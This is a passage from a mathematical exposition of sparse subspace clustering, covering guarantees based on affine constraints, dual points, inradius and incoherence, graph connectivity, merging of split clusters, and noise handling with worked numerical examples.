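For affine subspaces, Elhamifar and Vidal add the condition that the coefficients used to write each point sum to one. This is equivalent to appending a 1 to every data point and running the linear version, because the extra coordinate of the combination must equal 1. A point on a d-dimensional affine subspace then needs up to d + 1 others.

The condition also changes how the ℓ1 norm behaves. Coefficients that sum to one have an ℓ1 norm of at least 1, and it is exactly 1 when none of them is negative. Suppose the vertical lines x = −1 and x = 1 each contain points at heights 0, 1, 2 and 3. The point (1, 1) lies between others on its line, so it is a weighted average of them. Every such average has an ℓ1 norm of 1, whether it uses two points or three, so the norm no longer favours the sparser ones. But no combination with this minimum norm uses points from the other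 line. Li and colleagues prove that, for a point in the interior of its group, the minimum-norm combinations use only points from its own affine subspace exactly when that subspace does not meet the convex hull of the data points on the other subspaces.

The points at the ends are harder. Writing (1, 3) using only points on its own line requires coefficients with an ℓ1 norm of at least 2, as in 1.5 × (1, 2) − 0.5 × (1, 0). Adding a third of (−1, 3) to (1, 2) and subtracting a third of (−1, 0) also gives (1, 3), with an ℓ1 norm of only 5/3. ℓ1 minimisation therefore creates two false edges, each a third as strong as the correct one. This is possible because the parallel lines share a direction.

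Li and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition called affine independence. It requires the smallest affine subspace containing all L subspaces to have dimension d₁ + … + d_L + L − 1, the largest possible. Two lines in three dimensions satisfy it when they are neither parallel nor intersecting. The independent-subspace theorem then applies to every point, including those at the ends, again provided the remaining points on each subspace span it.

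The value of the sum-to-one condition depends mostly on the ambient dimension D. You et al. show that, for randomly placed affine subspaces, the version with the condition is guaranteed to work once D reaches d₁ + … + d_L + L − 1. Without the condition, the threshold is only one dimension higher. For five four-dimensional subspaces, the thresholds are 24 with the condition and 25 without it. In simulations, least squares failed as soon as D fell below these thresholds, while ℓ1 minimisation still worked at considerably lower dimensions.

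Their results on real data follow the same pattern. The condition consistently improved the clustering of motions in video, where the data had 57 dimensions on average. It made almost no difference for digits with 500 dimensions or photographs of objects with 1,024, but it mattered more when they shrank the photographs to a few pixels. Leaving out the condition also makes it possible to cluster much larger datasets. In 2020, solvers with the condition could handle about 10,000 points, while one without it could handle a million.

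## When the sparse combination stays inside the right subspace

When subspaces are not independent, points from other subspaces can sometimes reproduce a data point exactly. Whether ℓ1 minimisation uses them depends on the sum of the absolute coefficients in each combination.

### An exact condition for disjoint subspaces

Elhamifar and Vidal give an exact condition for disjoint subspaces. Let x be any nonzero vector that lies both in a subspace S and in the joint span of the other subspaces, so that x can be written as a linear combination of either the data points in S or the data points outside it. ℓ1 minimisation finds a subspace-preserving representation of every vector in S exactly when, for every such x, the smallest possible ℓ1 norm of the coefficients is strictly lower with the points in S than with the points outside it.

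The proof extends the one for independent subspaces. Suppose the combination with the smallest ℓ1 norm for some vector in S uses outside points, and let x be their total contribution. Then x lies in both S and the span of the other subspaces, so by the condition, replacing the outside points with inside ones would lower the norm, a contradiction. Conversely, if outside points can produce some nonzero x in S with an ℓ1 norm no larger than the smallest achievable with inside points, an optimal combination for x can use outside points. With independent subspaces, no nonzero x lies in both S and the span of the others, so the condition always holds.

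The condition can also be stated geometrically. The points of S and their negatives are the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided solid centred on the origin. The smallest ℓ1 norm of the coefficients that express x using S is the factor by which this polytope must grow to reach x. The condition is that the polytope of the inside points reaches x before that of the outside points when both grow at the same rate. In the hexagon example, the two points on the horizontal line form a segment that already reaches (1, 0), while the other four form a rectangle that must double in size. The outside polytope can reach x first if the subspaces are closer together or if the inside points are bunched in directions far from x.

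### A condition on the smallest angle

Comparing costs for every x is rarely practical, so Elhamifar and Vidal also derive a simpler condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. For points of unit length, it is

σ > √d · cos θ

Here d is the dimension of S, and θ is the smallest principal angle between S and any other subspace. Each set of d linearly independent data points in S forms a matrix, and σ is the largest of these matrices' smallest singular values. If d of the points are perpendicular to one another, σ is 1. If all the points lie near a smaller subspace, σ is close to 0.

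The condition comes from two bounds on the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. Points in S can produce any unit vector in S using coefficients with an ℓ1 norm of at most √d/σ. Any combination of points outside S that produces the same vector has an ℓ1 norm of at least 1/cos θ, because none of those points has a component larger than cos θ in the vector's direction.

Since σ is at most 1, the condition can hold only if cos θ is below 1/√d. So θ must exceed 60° for four-dimensional subspaces and about 70° for nine-dimensional ones, roughly the dimensions of the motion and face data. In practice the method works at much smaller angles. Elhamifar and Vidal measured smallest principal angles below 10° between motions in their video benchmark and between 10° and 20° for the faces.

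Their simulations also succeeded in cases where the condition could not hold. They placed three four-dimensional subspaces in 50 dimensions so that each lay in the span of the other two, with smallest angles ranging from 6° to 60°. The errors fell to zero once both the angle and the number of points were large enough. But at small angles, adding points made the clustering worse because it created more false edges.

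If two subspaces share a line, then θ = 0 and the condition fails regardless of where the points lie. Even the exact comparison of ℓ1 norms cannot hold for both subspaces, because each subspace's points would have to represent a nonzero vector on the shared line with a smaller ℓ1 norm than the other's. A guarantee for intersecting subspaces must therefore apply to the actual data points rather than every vector in the subspaces.

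### Dual points, inradius and incoherence

Soltanolkotabi and Candès prove a guarantee of this kind by giving each data point x a vector λ, called its dual point. They consider the vectors in x's subspace whose inner product with every other data point in that subspace is between −1 and 1, and choose as λ the one with the largest inner product with x. If several vectors tie, they choose the shortest.

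Each of the other points in the subspace has an inner product with λ of at most 1 in absolute value, so a combination of them whose coefficients have ℓ1 norm s has an inner product with λ of at most s. Any combination of these points that produces x must therefore have coefficients with an ℓ1 norm of at least ⟨λ, x⟩. By linear programming duality, the smallest such norm equals this bound.

If every outside point has a score strictly less than 1 in absolute value, then any combination for x that uses outside points has coefficients whose ℓ1 norm is greater than the score of x. This norm is therefore greater than the smallest ℓ1 norm achievable with inside points alone, so ℓ1 minimisation never selects a combination that uses outside points.

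This argument gives a sufficient condition, which Soltanolkotabi and Candès express geometrically by separating λ into its length and its dual direction, the unit vector v = λ/‖λ‖. They bound the length using the inradius r, the radius of the largest ball within the subspace that fits inside the polytope formed by the other points and their negatives. Every vector in this polytope has a score of at most 1. The vector rv is in the polytope and has a score of r‖λ‖, so ‖λ‖ is at most 1/r.

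An outside point z therefore scores at most |⟨z, v⟩|/r. The largest value of |⟨z, v⟩| over all outside points is the incoherence μ. If

μ < r

then every optimal representation of x is subspace-preserving. This is the point-by-point form that Li and colleagues give. The original theorem covers a whole subspace at once by using the largest incoherence and the smallest inradius among its points.

The inradius r measures how evenly the points are spread. *Basis Pursuit and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Subspace-preserving Recovery* (Robinson, Vidal and You, 2019) shows that r = cos γ, where γ is the largest angle between any direction in the subspace and the nearest data point or its negative. For example, if the nearest point or its negative is never more than 30° away, r is at least cos 30° ≈ 0.87. The theorem requires every outside point to be at an angle of more than γ from both v and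 −v.

The angle condition requires every direction in one subspace to be far from every direction in the others. The new condition involves only the outside points and one dual direction per data point, so two subspaces can share a line if no outside point is too close to a dual direction. Soltanolkotabi and Candès show that any arrangement satisfying the angle condition also satisfies the new one.

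### A plane with badly spread points

Soltanolkotabi and Candès describe how ℓ1 minimisation can fail when nearly all the points in a plane lie close to one line. As a small example, suppose the data contain three points in the plane x₃ = 0, namely e₂ = (0, 1, 0) and (cos ε, ±sin ε, 0). When ε is small, the last two are almost parallel to each other and nearly perpendicular to e₂. The data also contain the points ±(0, cos 30°, sin 30°) on one line and ±(0, cos 30°, −sin 30°) on another. The three subspaces are disjoint.

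Within the plane, the only way to produce e₂ is to subtract one of the nearly parallel points from the other and scale up the small difference. The coefficients then have an ℓ1 norm of 1/sin ε, or 11.5 when ε = 5°. Adding the points on the two lines cancels their heights and produces e₂ with an ℓ1 norm of only 1/cos 30°, or 1.15. ℓ1 minimisation therefore selects points from the wrong subspaces until ε exceeds 60°.

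The false edges are also strong. After the usual rescaling of coefficients, e₂ has coefficients of 1 on both lines. At ε = 5°, the other two points in the plane have coefficients of only 0.17 on e₂.

Better coverage of the plane solves the problem. If we add a point to the plane 8° from e₂, the ℓ1 norm of the inside combination at ε = 5° falls from 11.5 to 1.14, just below that of the outside combination.

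Soltanolkotabi and Candès point out that ℓ0 minimisation can still succeed when the points are badly spread, because it ignores the size of the coefficients. In this example the two combinations would tie, since each uses two points. ℓ0 minimisation would select the correct one if it took three points from outside the subspace to produce e₂.

The dual point of e₂ is (0, 1/sin ε, 0), so the points on the lines have scores of cos 30°/sin ε in absolute value. This is below 1 exactly when ε is above 60°, so the score test gives the correct threshold. The inradius test is less precise. The incoherence is cos 30°, or 0.87, while the inradius is the smaller of sin ε and cos ε, which never exceeds 0.71. At ε = 70°, the representation of e₂ is correct, but the theorem does not guarantee it, because the inradius is determined by the worst-covered direction in the plane, which is no longer e₂ at that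 angle.

### Fixed subspaces with random points

To express their theorem in terms of dimensions and numbers of points, Soltanolkotabi and Candés assume random data. In their semi-random model the subspaces are fixed, and each contains ρd + 1 points drawn uniformly from its unit vectors, so ρ is roughly the number of points per dimension. If every subspace has dimension d, all representations are subspace-preserving with high probability when every pair satisfies

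aff(S, S′)/√d < c √(log ρ) / (4√2 (2 log N + t))

The logarithms are natural. A larger t makes the bound stricter but increases the guaranteed probability of success. The constant c depends on ρ and can be 1/√8 once ρ is large enough. The left side is the affinity divided by its maximum, so apart from logarithms and constants, the theorem allows affinities up to a fixed fraction of √d.

Each dimension that two subspaces share adds 1 to their squared affinity. The theorem can therefore hold when the dimension of the intersection is a small fraction of d, as long as the remaining angles are not too small. This was the main theoretical advance over the angle condition, which rules out any intersection.

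The logarithms and constants make the actual bound very strict. For ten-dimensional subspaces with 100 points per dimension and N = 10⁴ (about ten subspaces), the bound is about 0.007 when c = 1/√8 and t = 0. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share a single line have a normalised affinity of at least 1/√10, or about 0.32, more than 40 times the bound.

Even random subspaces can fail this test. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language-model activations, two random ten-dimensional subspaces are nearly perpendicular. Their normalised affinity is about √(10/4096), or 0.05, which is still seven times the test's limit. They fail because of how the proof works. It first bounds the incoherence in terms of the affinity, and here that bound is about 1.15, which is uninformative because the inner product of two unit vectors never exceeds 1.

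In simulations, the method handled much larger affinities than the theorem covers. Soltanolkotabi and Candès drew 200 points from each of two ten-dimensional subspaces in 200 dimensions and averaged the results over 20 trials. The representations stayed subspace-preserving with up to three shared dimensions. At three, the normalised affinity is at least 0.55, while the theorem's bound for this set-up is about 0.009. With up to six shared dimensions, spectral clustering still made almost no errors despite false edges.

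A harder test used three 20-dimensional subspaces in only 40 dimensions, so every data point could be written as a combination of points from the other subspaces. The largest normalised affinity was 0.9, and there were 3.25 points per dimension. The algorithm still found the correct number of subspaces and clustered every point correctly.

These simulations, like the theorem, use evenly spread points. Wang and Xu (2013), in *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, object that this assumption poorly fits the motion and face data, which vary mostly along a few directions of each subspace. Such data are closer to the badly spread plane, with a smaller inradius than the random model predicts. The condition μ < r still applies to them, but estimates based on affinity alone may be too optimistic.

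### Random subspaces

In the fully random model, the subspaces are random as well as the points. Soltanolkotabi and Candés prove that all representations are subspace-preserving with high probability if

d < c² log ρ / (12 log N) · D

The allowed dimension therefore grows almost in proportion to D, whereas the angle condition would limit it to a multiple of √D. It depends on the number of subspaces only through log N, so the subspaces' dimensions can add up to far more than D. If the subspaces were independent, their dimensions could add up to at most D.

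With D = 4,096, 100 points per dimension and N = 10⁴, the theorem allows subspace dimensions up to 21, so it covers the random ten-dimensional subspaces that failed the affinity test. Its proof bounds the incoherence directly, using the fact that a random dual direction is almost perpendicular to a random outside point. For these subspaces, the incoherence is at most about 0.12, while the inradius is at least about 0.17.

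This guarantee assumes that the subspaces point in random directions. Related categories of data may well have subspaces that are much closer together than random ones, so having 4,096 dimensions is not enough to extend the guarantee to real activations.

The theorem is also too conservative when D is small. For ten subspaces in 50 dimensions, Soltanolkotabi and Candès report that representations remain subspace-preserving up to a subspace dimension between 7 and 10. With 100 points per dimension, the theorem's limit on d is about 0.3, so it guarantees nothing even for lines (d = 1). They estimate that a version of the theorem for very large D is within a factor of 8 to 10 of the simulations.

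Clustering can still work when the representations are not subspace-preserving. In a test with 20 random subspaces of dimension d in a 50-dimensional space and 4d points on each, false edges appeared once d exceeded about 10, but the gap in the Laplacian's eigenvalues still gave the correct number of subspaces at d = 25.

### Sharper conditions since 2012

Robinson and colleagues found an exact condition for a single data point x. The dual point has to lie in the subspace of x, but adding a vector perpendicular to that subspace can change only the scores of points outside it. Every optimal representation of x is subspace-preserving if and only if some choice of dual point and perpendicular vector brings all the outside scores strictly between −1 and 1.

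This matters for the two planes from the comparison with nearest neighbours, where the dual point of the horizontal point at 20° has length 1.15 and the same direction as the point itself. The vertical point at 10° scores about 1.07, so the original score test fails even though ℓ1 minimisation chooses correctly. Adding a downward component of length 0.5 to the dual point lowers that score to 0.98 and changes the score of the other vertical point, at 100°, from −0.19 to −0.68. Both scores are now within the limits, which proves the representation is correct.

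If the vertical plane also contained a point at −10°, that point would score 1.07 too, and the downward component would raise its score because the point lies below the horizontal plane. No perpendicular component can bring both scores below 1, which agrees with the earlier finding that ℓ1 minimisation selects vertical points in this case.

The original theorem can also fail to apply when the subspaces are independent, and the same refinement fixes this. If we remove one of the two lines from the example with the badly spread plane, the plane and the remaining line are independent, so correct representations are certain. But at ε = 5° the incoherence is still 0.87, which exceeds the inradius of 0.09, so the original theorem does not apply. With the refinement, we can choose a perpendicular component that reduces the score of every point on the line to zero.

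Robinson and colleagues also connect the dual points to the polytope condition. Checking a finite set of dual points is enough to guarantee a correct representation for every vector in a subspace. These points are the corners of a second polytope, defined by the scores. The researchers prove that this check is equivalent to Elhamifar and Vidal's comparison of ℓ1 norms.

These conditions explain why the method works, but they cannot certify a clustering of unlabelled data, because checking them requires knowing which points lie outside each subspace. Another obstacle is that checking μ < r is NP-hard in general, as Soltanolkotabi and Candès note, although testing the scores directly is tractable.

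Later work has not removed the logarithms from the affinity bound. *Robust subspace clustering* (2013) extends the random analysis to noisy data, where the affinity can again come within a logarithmic factor of its maximum. *Noisy ℓ0-Sparse Subspace Clustering on Dimensionality Reduced Data* (2022) reports a less restrictive condition for a version that penalises the number of nonzero coefficients. When the number of points grows almost exponentially with d, the ℓ1 guarantee requires the affinity between subspaces to shrink to zero, while the ℓ0 guarantee only requires it to stay below a data-dependent bound.

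However, this comparison is between two sufficient conditions, so it does not show that ℓ1 minimisation fails on such data. Exponentially many points should help, and *Robust subspace clustering* calls that case "especially easy". The ℓ0 problem is also NP-hard, so a guarantee for its exact solution may not apply to what a practical algorithm finds.

### Points that lie in an intersection

Without information from outside the model, such as which object a tracked point belongs to, no method can determine the correct label of a point that lies exactly in the intersection of two subspaces. The point satisfies the equations of both, so moving it from one group to the other leaves the subspaces and the fit unchanged.

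ℓ1 minimisation represents such a point using whichever nearby points are cheapest, from one subspace or both. Points in both subspaces can also use it in their own representations, so it may join two groups that would otherwise be separate. Spectral clustering can tolerate a few such links, but it still has to put the shared point in a single group.

The guarantees for intersecting subspaces do not resolve this ambiguity, because they apply to data points that each lie on only one subspace. In the random models, a point lies in the intersection of two different subspaces of the same dimension with probability zero, and Wang and Xu explicitly exclude such points from their definition of overlapping subspaces.

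## Why one subspace can be split into several clusters

The guarantees so far rule out false edges, which join points from different subspaces. Correct clustering also requires the points within each subspace to form one connected piece of the similarity graph, and ruling out false edges does not ensure this. As Wang and colleagues point out, a graph with no edges has no false edges, and neither does one that joins the points of each subspace in separate pairs. Sparsity increases the risk of splitting a subspace, because a point on a d-dimensional subspace is usually represented using only d others, however many are available.

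If the similarity graph on a subspace's points splits into several disconnected pieces, the algorithm will likely over-segment the subspace, putting its points in several clusters. Giving the algorithm the correct number of subspaces, L, does not solve this, because a split subspace takes up at least two of the L clusters, and two other subspaces may then have to share one.

### Two and three dimensions

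Nasihatkon and Hartley (2011), in *Graph Connectivity In Sparse Subspace Clustering*, proved that the points of a two- or three-dimensional subspace always form one connected piece if they are in general position and no d + 1 of them lie on a flat set of dimension d − 1, where d is the dimension of the subspace. The second condition makes each representation unique. Randomly drawn points almost always meet both conditions.

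The proof includes −v along with every point v, since a negative coefficient on v is equivalent to a positive one on −v. For unit vectors in a plane, each point then uses the nearest point on each side around the circle. These links go all the way around the circle, so the points form a single connected piece.

In three dimensions, each point lies inside a triangle on the sphere, whose corners are the three points it uses. Two of these triangles overlap exactly when one of the two points uses the other. If the graph had two separate pieces, A and B, their triangles could not overlap, so B would have to fit inside a hole left by A. Nasihatkon and Hartley show that every such hole covers less than half the sphere, so the region outside it covers more than half. That region would have to fit inside a hole left by B, which is impossible because B's holes also cover less than half the sphere.

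This argument fails in four dimensions, where the unit vectors form a three-dimensional sphere. On this sphere, two rings can pass through each other like links in a chain without either one enclosing the other.

### Two circles in four dimensions

The counterexample that Nasihatkon and Hartley give uses such rings. It places points near two circles, one in the plane of the first two coordinates and one in the plane of the last two:

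(cos θ, sin θ, ±δ, ±δ) and (±δ, ±δ, cos θ, sin θ)

Suppose θ takes the values 0°, 20°, …, 160° and δ = 0.1, which gives 36 points near each circle. Angles from 180° to 340° would only add the opposites of these points, and each point would then be represented by its opposite alone.

The point (1, 0, δ, δ) has neighbours at ±20° with the same offsets. (The one at −20° is the opposite of a data point at 160°, so its coefficient changes sign.) Adding half of each neighbour gives (cos 20°, 0, δ, δ), whose first coordinate is about 0.06 too small. Adding 0.03 times each of the points (1, 0, −δ, δ) and (1, 0, δ, −δ) makes up the difference without changing the other coordinates, because their offsets cancel. The ℓ1 norm of this combination is 2 − cos 20°, or 1.06.

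The dual-point test from the previous section confirms that the best combination includes no points near the other circle, because they all score at most 0.57, below the limit of 1. By symmetry, every point is a combination of only points near its own circle. The graph therefore has two pieces, even though each piece spans all four dimensions.

With this spacing, the same thing happens for any δ between about 0.046 and 0.66. The exact coordinates are not in general position, because the four points that share an angle span only three dimensions. A small enough random shift corrects this without changing which other points each point uses, so the failure does not depend on the points' special position. Nasihatkon and Hartley describe a similar construction for higher dimensions but do not give the proof.

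Points can also be close together without being connected. At δ = 0.66, some points are closer to a point near the other circle (0.15 away) than to any other point near their own (0.35 away), but ℓ1 minimisation does not join the circles.

Such splits may be uncommon when points are spread evenly. In the earlier simulations with three four-dimensional subspaces, the clustering was perfect whenever the graph had no false edges, which suggests that the points in each subspace formed a single connected piece.

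### One large subspace or two small ones

Separating the two circles is not obviously a mistake. At δ = 0 the points lie exactly on the circles, and two planes fit them as well as one four-dimensional space does. Under the general-position convention, the planes are the better description, because any three points on one circle are linearly dependent, and the convention rules out such dependence in a four-dimensional subspace. With a small random offset, the points no longer fit on two planes, and the four-dimensional space satisfies the convention. ℓ1 minimisation still separates the circles at δ = 0.1, as it does at δ = 0.

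Whether one cluster or two is better depends on the purpose. Someone looking for circular features in a language model would want the split. If one circle represented days of the week and the other months of the year, two clusters would describe the model better than one four-dimensional cluster, and the offsets might be minor variation from context. But if the points were tracks from a single rigid object, which can span four dimensions, splitting them would wrongly count one object as two.

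### Gaps between points

The theorem for two and three dimensions counts any nonzero coefficient as an edge, however small. Ackermann, Yang and Rosenhahn (2016), in *Unbiased Sparse Subspace Clustering By Selective Pursuit*, show that connectivity in this sense is not enough to keep a subspace in one cluster when its points come in separate bunches.

Suppose a plane contains two bunches of unit vectors, with 2° between neighbours in each bunch and a 20° gap between the bunches. Sparse subspace clustering writes a point bordering the gap as a combination of its close neighbour and the nearest point across the gap. Their coefficients are in the ratio sin 20° to sin 2°, so the graph edge across the gap is only about a tenth as strong as the edge to the close neighbour. Collecting more points in the same bunches weakens it further, to about a hundredth if the spacing falls to 0.2°.

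In their own example in a plane, Ackermann and colleagues found that the two bunches were almost disconnected at 20°. They also found that two bunches of 20 points in a three-dimensional subspace were almost disconnected at 45°. An approximate ℓ0 method was strongly affected too, so the problem is not specific to the ℓ1 norm.

One proposal is to find each point's usual neighbours and then add other points that lie close to the span of those neighbours. This reduced the effect of the gap, but each test contained only one subspace, so the results do not show how often the extra edges would join different subspaces.

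Near-duplicates are an extreme case of the same problem. Abdolali, Gillis and Rahmati note in *Scalable and Robust Sparse Subspace Clustering Using Randomized Clustering and Multilayer Graphs* (2018) that two almost identical points may each be represented using only the other, which separates them from the rest of their subspace.

### Merging the pieces

If the points of one subspace split into several connected pieces, each piece should still span that subspace. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the span of each piece and merge pieces whose spans are equal. They prove that this clusters noiseless data correctly if there are no false edges, the points of each subspace are in general position, and no two subspaces are identical.

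In general position, a point on a d-dimensional subspace needs at least d others to represent it. Each piece therefore contains at least d + 1 points, enough to span the whole subspace. In the circle example, both pieces span all four dimensions when δ = 0.1, so the procedure merges them. When δ = 0, they span different planes and stay separate. Someone looking for circular features might therefore prefer to skip the merging step.

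With noise, the spans of two pieces from the same subspace are almost never equal, so Wang and colleagues instead pick d points at random from each piece with at least d points and compute the subspace they span. They repeatedly merge the closest subspaces, measuring distance by the sum of the squared sines of the principal angles, until L remain. This version needs both L and d and assumes all the subspaces have the same dimension, so it loses one of the main advantages of sparse subspace clustering.

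It also tolerates very little noise. Let σ_min be the smallest singular value of any matrix made of d points from one subspace. The earlier angle condition needed only one well-spread set of d points, but this condition depends on the worst set, so a single pair of nearly parallel points can make σ_min tiny. If r is the inradius, the theorem requires the noise in each point to have length less than

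r²σ_min / (16(1 + r))

For r = 0.5 and σ_min = 0.1, the limit is about 0.001 for points of length 1. Wang and colleagues expect σ_min to shrink exponentially as the number of points grows.

They also show that the dependence on σ_min is unavoidable if the noise can be chosen adversarially. Take the points (1, ε), (−1, ε), (ε, 1) and (ε, −1) in a plane, where σ_min = √2 ε. Moving each point by ε produces (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), two opposite pairs on perpendicular lines. ℓ1 minimisation joins only the points within each pair. If the same happens in a second plane perpendicular to the first, the data lie on four mutually perpendicular lines, and it is impossible to tell from the data which two lines came from the same plane.

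Random noise can be less damaging. Wang and colleagues tested points near pairs of circles in two four-dimensional subspaces of a five-dimensional space. Spectral clustering with two clusters classified 73% of the noiseless points and 77% of the noisy points correctly. Using four clusters and then merging them by their spans raised these figures to 99% and 93%. However, they had constructed the data and so knew there were four pieces, which an analyst would not usually know.

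Chen, Li and You (2020) object in *Stochastic Sparse Subspace Clustering* that merging works only when the graph has no false edges. One false edge can join pieces from different subspaces, and their combined span then matches neither subspace. Finding the pieces by spectral clustering, as in the test above, reduces this risk because it can cut weak false edges, but the theorem does not cover that procedure.

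### Encouraging points to share neighbours

Other remedies try to keep each subspace connected from the start. One is to make points choose the same few neighbours, by minimising

‖C‖₁ + λ Σᵢ ‖cⁱ‖₂

The first term is the ℓ1 norm, and cⁱ is row i of C, which contains the coefficients that the other points give to point i. The second term is a row-sparsity penalty. If two points both give a coefficient of 1 to the same neighbour, that row contributes √2, or about 1.41, to the penalty, whereas two different neighbours' rows would contribute 2.

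Too large a λ joins different subspaces. In the earlier example of three lines at angles −θ, 0° and θ, the correct representation uses all six rows. The two points on the middle line could be partly represented by the four outer points, whose rows are already in use, so adding small coefficients to those rows barely increases the second term. Overall, this change reduces the second term by more than it increases the ℓ1 norm whenever λ exceeds 1/cos θ − 1. This threshold is 1 for the hexagon, where θ = 60°, but only about 0.015 at θ = 10°.

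Abdolali and colleagues restrict the choice more directly by letting points use only a small set of anchor points. To spread the anchors across the data, they repeatedly split the most scattered group along a random direction, then take the point nearest the centre of each final group. They build several graphs from different sets of anchors and combine them, favouring connections that appear in most of the graphs.

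The test used two four-dimensional subspaces, each with 160 points near two circles. Standard sparse subspace clustering classified 75% of the points correctly, and the version with 50 anchors classified all of them correctly. The 75% result is hard to interpret because the formula for the data also generates the negative of every point. An exact solver would have joined each point only to its negative, instead of producing the reported four large pieces.

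Each d-dimensional subspace needs at least d + 1 anchors, because an anchor cannot represent itself. With fewer, points may have to use anchors from other subspaces. But when subspaces are closely aligned, a large set of anchors creates more opportunities for false edges. In a noisy test with 3,000 points on three ten-dimensional subspaces, a single graph with 1,000 anchors gave an accuracy below 70%. Dividing the same total number of anchors among nine graphs raised the accuracy above 99%.

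Denser representations can also help keep a subspace in one cluster. Chen and colleagues prove that randomly leaving out points while fitting the coefficients has the same average effect as penalising the squared coefficients, which spreads each representation over more points. For the affine version, Li and colleagues show that one dense representation in each subspace is enough for correct clustering if there are no false edges. An interior point's sparse and dense weighted averages have the same ℓ1 norm in this version, so the result can depend on which average the solver returns.

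Splitting one group can affect the others. When Abdolali and colleagues clustered images of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 with an existing large-scale variant of sparse subspace clustering, the variant split the 1s and put the 2s and 3s together. On the digits 1, 2 and 3, three such variants classified about 51% of images correctly, while the anchor method reached 98%. But on 2, 3 and 5, the same three variants scored between 94% and 97%, and the anchor method scored 88%.

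## Noise, corrupted entries and outliers

Real data depart from the union-of-subspaces model in four main ways. Small noise can affect every entry of every data point, for example when a tracker slightly misplaces a point in each video frame. Large errors can affect a few entries, for example where shadows or reflections appear in photographs of faces. Some entries may be missing, for example when an object blocks a tracked point for a few frames. Some data points may be outliers, which lie on none of the subspaces. Each problem needs its own change to the method, and the guarantees are much stronger for random disturbances than for structured ones.

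### Allowing for noise

The basic method requires x_i = Xc_i exactly. With noise and fewer than D other points, this equation usually has no solution. With more points it has solutions, but they must reproduce the noise in x_i as well, and points from the wrong subspaces can help with that. The usual remedy is the Lasso, a regression method that accepts some error in exchange for smaller coefficients:

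minimise ½‖x_i − Xc_i‖² + λ‖c_i‖₁ subject to c_ii = 0

Suppose (1, 0.1) is a noisy point from the horizontal line in the plane, and the other data points are (1, 0) on the same line and (0, 1) on the vertical line. Writing the noisy point exactly as a combination of the other two gives (1, 0) a coefficient of 1 and (0, 1) a coefficient of 0.1, which creates a false edge. The Lasso lowers both coefficients by λ, stopping at zero. For λ between 0.1 and 1, only the correct edge remains. A smaller λ keeps the false edge, while a λ of 1 or more removes both edges.

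A point's coefficients are all zero once λ reaches the point's largest absolute inner product with any other point. If unit-length points are evenly spread over a d-dimensional subspace, their inner products are typically about 1/√d, so λ cannot be much larger than that. *Robust subspace clustering* therefore uses λ = 1/√d, or about 0.32 for d = 10. In simulations, this gave each point about d/2 correct edges, compared with d for the exact method on noiseless data. It produced no false edges in a test with 22 random subspaces of 10 to 200 dimensions in a 2,000-dimensional space, where the noise was about 30% as long as the signal.

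The analyst usually does not know d, but can estimate it for each point in a first run that minimises ‖c_i‖₁ while allowing an error of length up to 2σ, where σ is the length of the noise relative to the signal. In the simulations the resulting norm was about √d/4, so a second run uses λ = 1/(4‖c_i‖₁). This handles subspaces of very different dimensions but requires an estimate of σ.

The rule also worked on two motion-capture recordings of a person doing seven or eight activities, such as walking, jumping and drinking. Each data point contained 42 sensor measurements from one moment. The method put 3.5% and 4.4% of the points in the wrong activity, compared with 17.1% and 12.5% for spectral clustering on a nearest-neighbour graph. These are the best results over a range of settings for each method, and both methods were given the number of activities, so an analyst without labels might do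 worse. But the best λ was within 25% of the rule's value in both recordings.

### How much noise the guarantees allow

Noise is harder to analyse here than in ordinary regression, because it affects the points used in the combination as well as the point they represent. Wang and Xu first consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the noise. For clean points of length 1, they prove that some λ gives every point a nonzero, subspace-preserving representation if no noise vector is longer than

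r(r − μ)/(2 + 7r)

Here r is the smallest inradius and μ is the largest incoherence. Since r is at most 1, the limit never exceeds 1/9. For the random ten-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions from the earlier example, r is about 0.17 and μ is about 0.12, so the noise can be at most about 0.3% of the signal's length.

This guarantee is strict, but it makes no other assumption about the noise, so it also covers errors in the model. With the motion and face data, for example, we can treat the weaker variation within each subspace as noise around a smaller subspace, which will probably increase the inradius but also makes the noise larger. Wang and Xu point out that the guarantee applies if any such division of the data into signal and noise meets the condition, even if the analyst doesn't know which one does.

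Random noise does less harm because it rarely points towards another subspace. In D dimensions, a random noise vector of length δ typically has an inner product of about δ/√D with a clean point of unit length, and about δ²/√D with another independent noise vector. These errors must stay small compared with the inner products between clean points. If the subspace dimension d is fixed, δ can grow roughly in proportion to D^¼, so the noise can eventually be longer than the signal. At D = 4,096, noise twice as long as the signal typically changes an inner product by about 0.08.

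The table compares the noise lengths that the two analyses allow, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Data | Noise | Wang and Xu | *Robust subspace clustering* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Worst case | r(r − μ) | No result |
| Random points on fixed subspaces | Random | (D^¼/√d)(1 − aff/√d) | 1 − aff/√d |
| Random points on random subspaces | Random | (D^¼/√d)(1 − √(d/D)) | 1 − √(d/D) |

Wang and Xu's result allows more noise than the one in *Robust subspace clustering* when d is below about √D (64 for D = 4,096), and less when d is larger. *Robust subspace clustering* also proves that each point has at least a constant multiple of d/log ρ correct edges, where ρ is the number of points per dimension, while Wang and Xu guarantee only one. Neither analysis covers the spectral clustering step.

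Wang and Xu's theorem for random noise allows noise longer than the signal only when D is very large. With the inradius and incoherence of the ten-dimensional example, it allows noise of about 1.2% of the signal's length, only four times the worst-case figure. With the same d and number of points, D would have to reach about 12 million for the noise to be as long as the signal.

Their simulations are more encouraging. With 100 two-dimensional subspaces in 100 dimensions and noise 20% as long as the signal, a wide range of λ still gave no false edges. Increasing the subspace dimension d did more harm. Even with only three subspaces, no λ worked once d was large enough.

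Noise causes another problem for greedy methods, which choose one neighbour at a time. They pick the point with the largest absolute inner product with the residual, the unexplained part of x_i, then subtract what that point explains and repeat. As less of the signal remains, the noise pushes the residual further out of the correct subspace. Wu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering using Greedy Neighbor Selection*, prove that the chosen points still lie in the correct subspace if the noise and the residual's angle to that subspace are small enough. Their condition depends on the smallest principal angle between the subspace and each of the others, so it cannot hold if the subspace shares a line with another.

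They also found that matching pursuit can cluster better than orthogonal matching pursuit, another greedy method, with less computation. Matching pursuit subtracts only the newest neighbour's contribution, while orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen neighbours at every step. When the subspaces are well separated and the noise is low, matching pursuit leaves more of the signal in the residual, which keeps the residual closer to the correct subspace.

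### Large errors in a few entries

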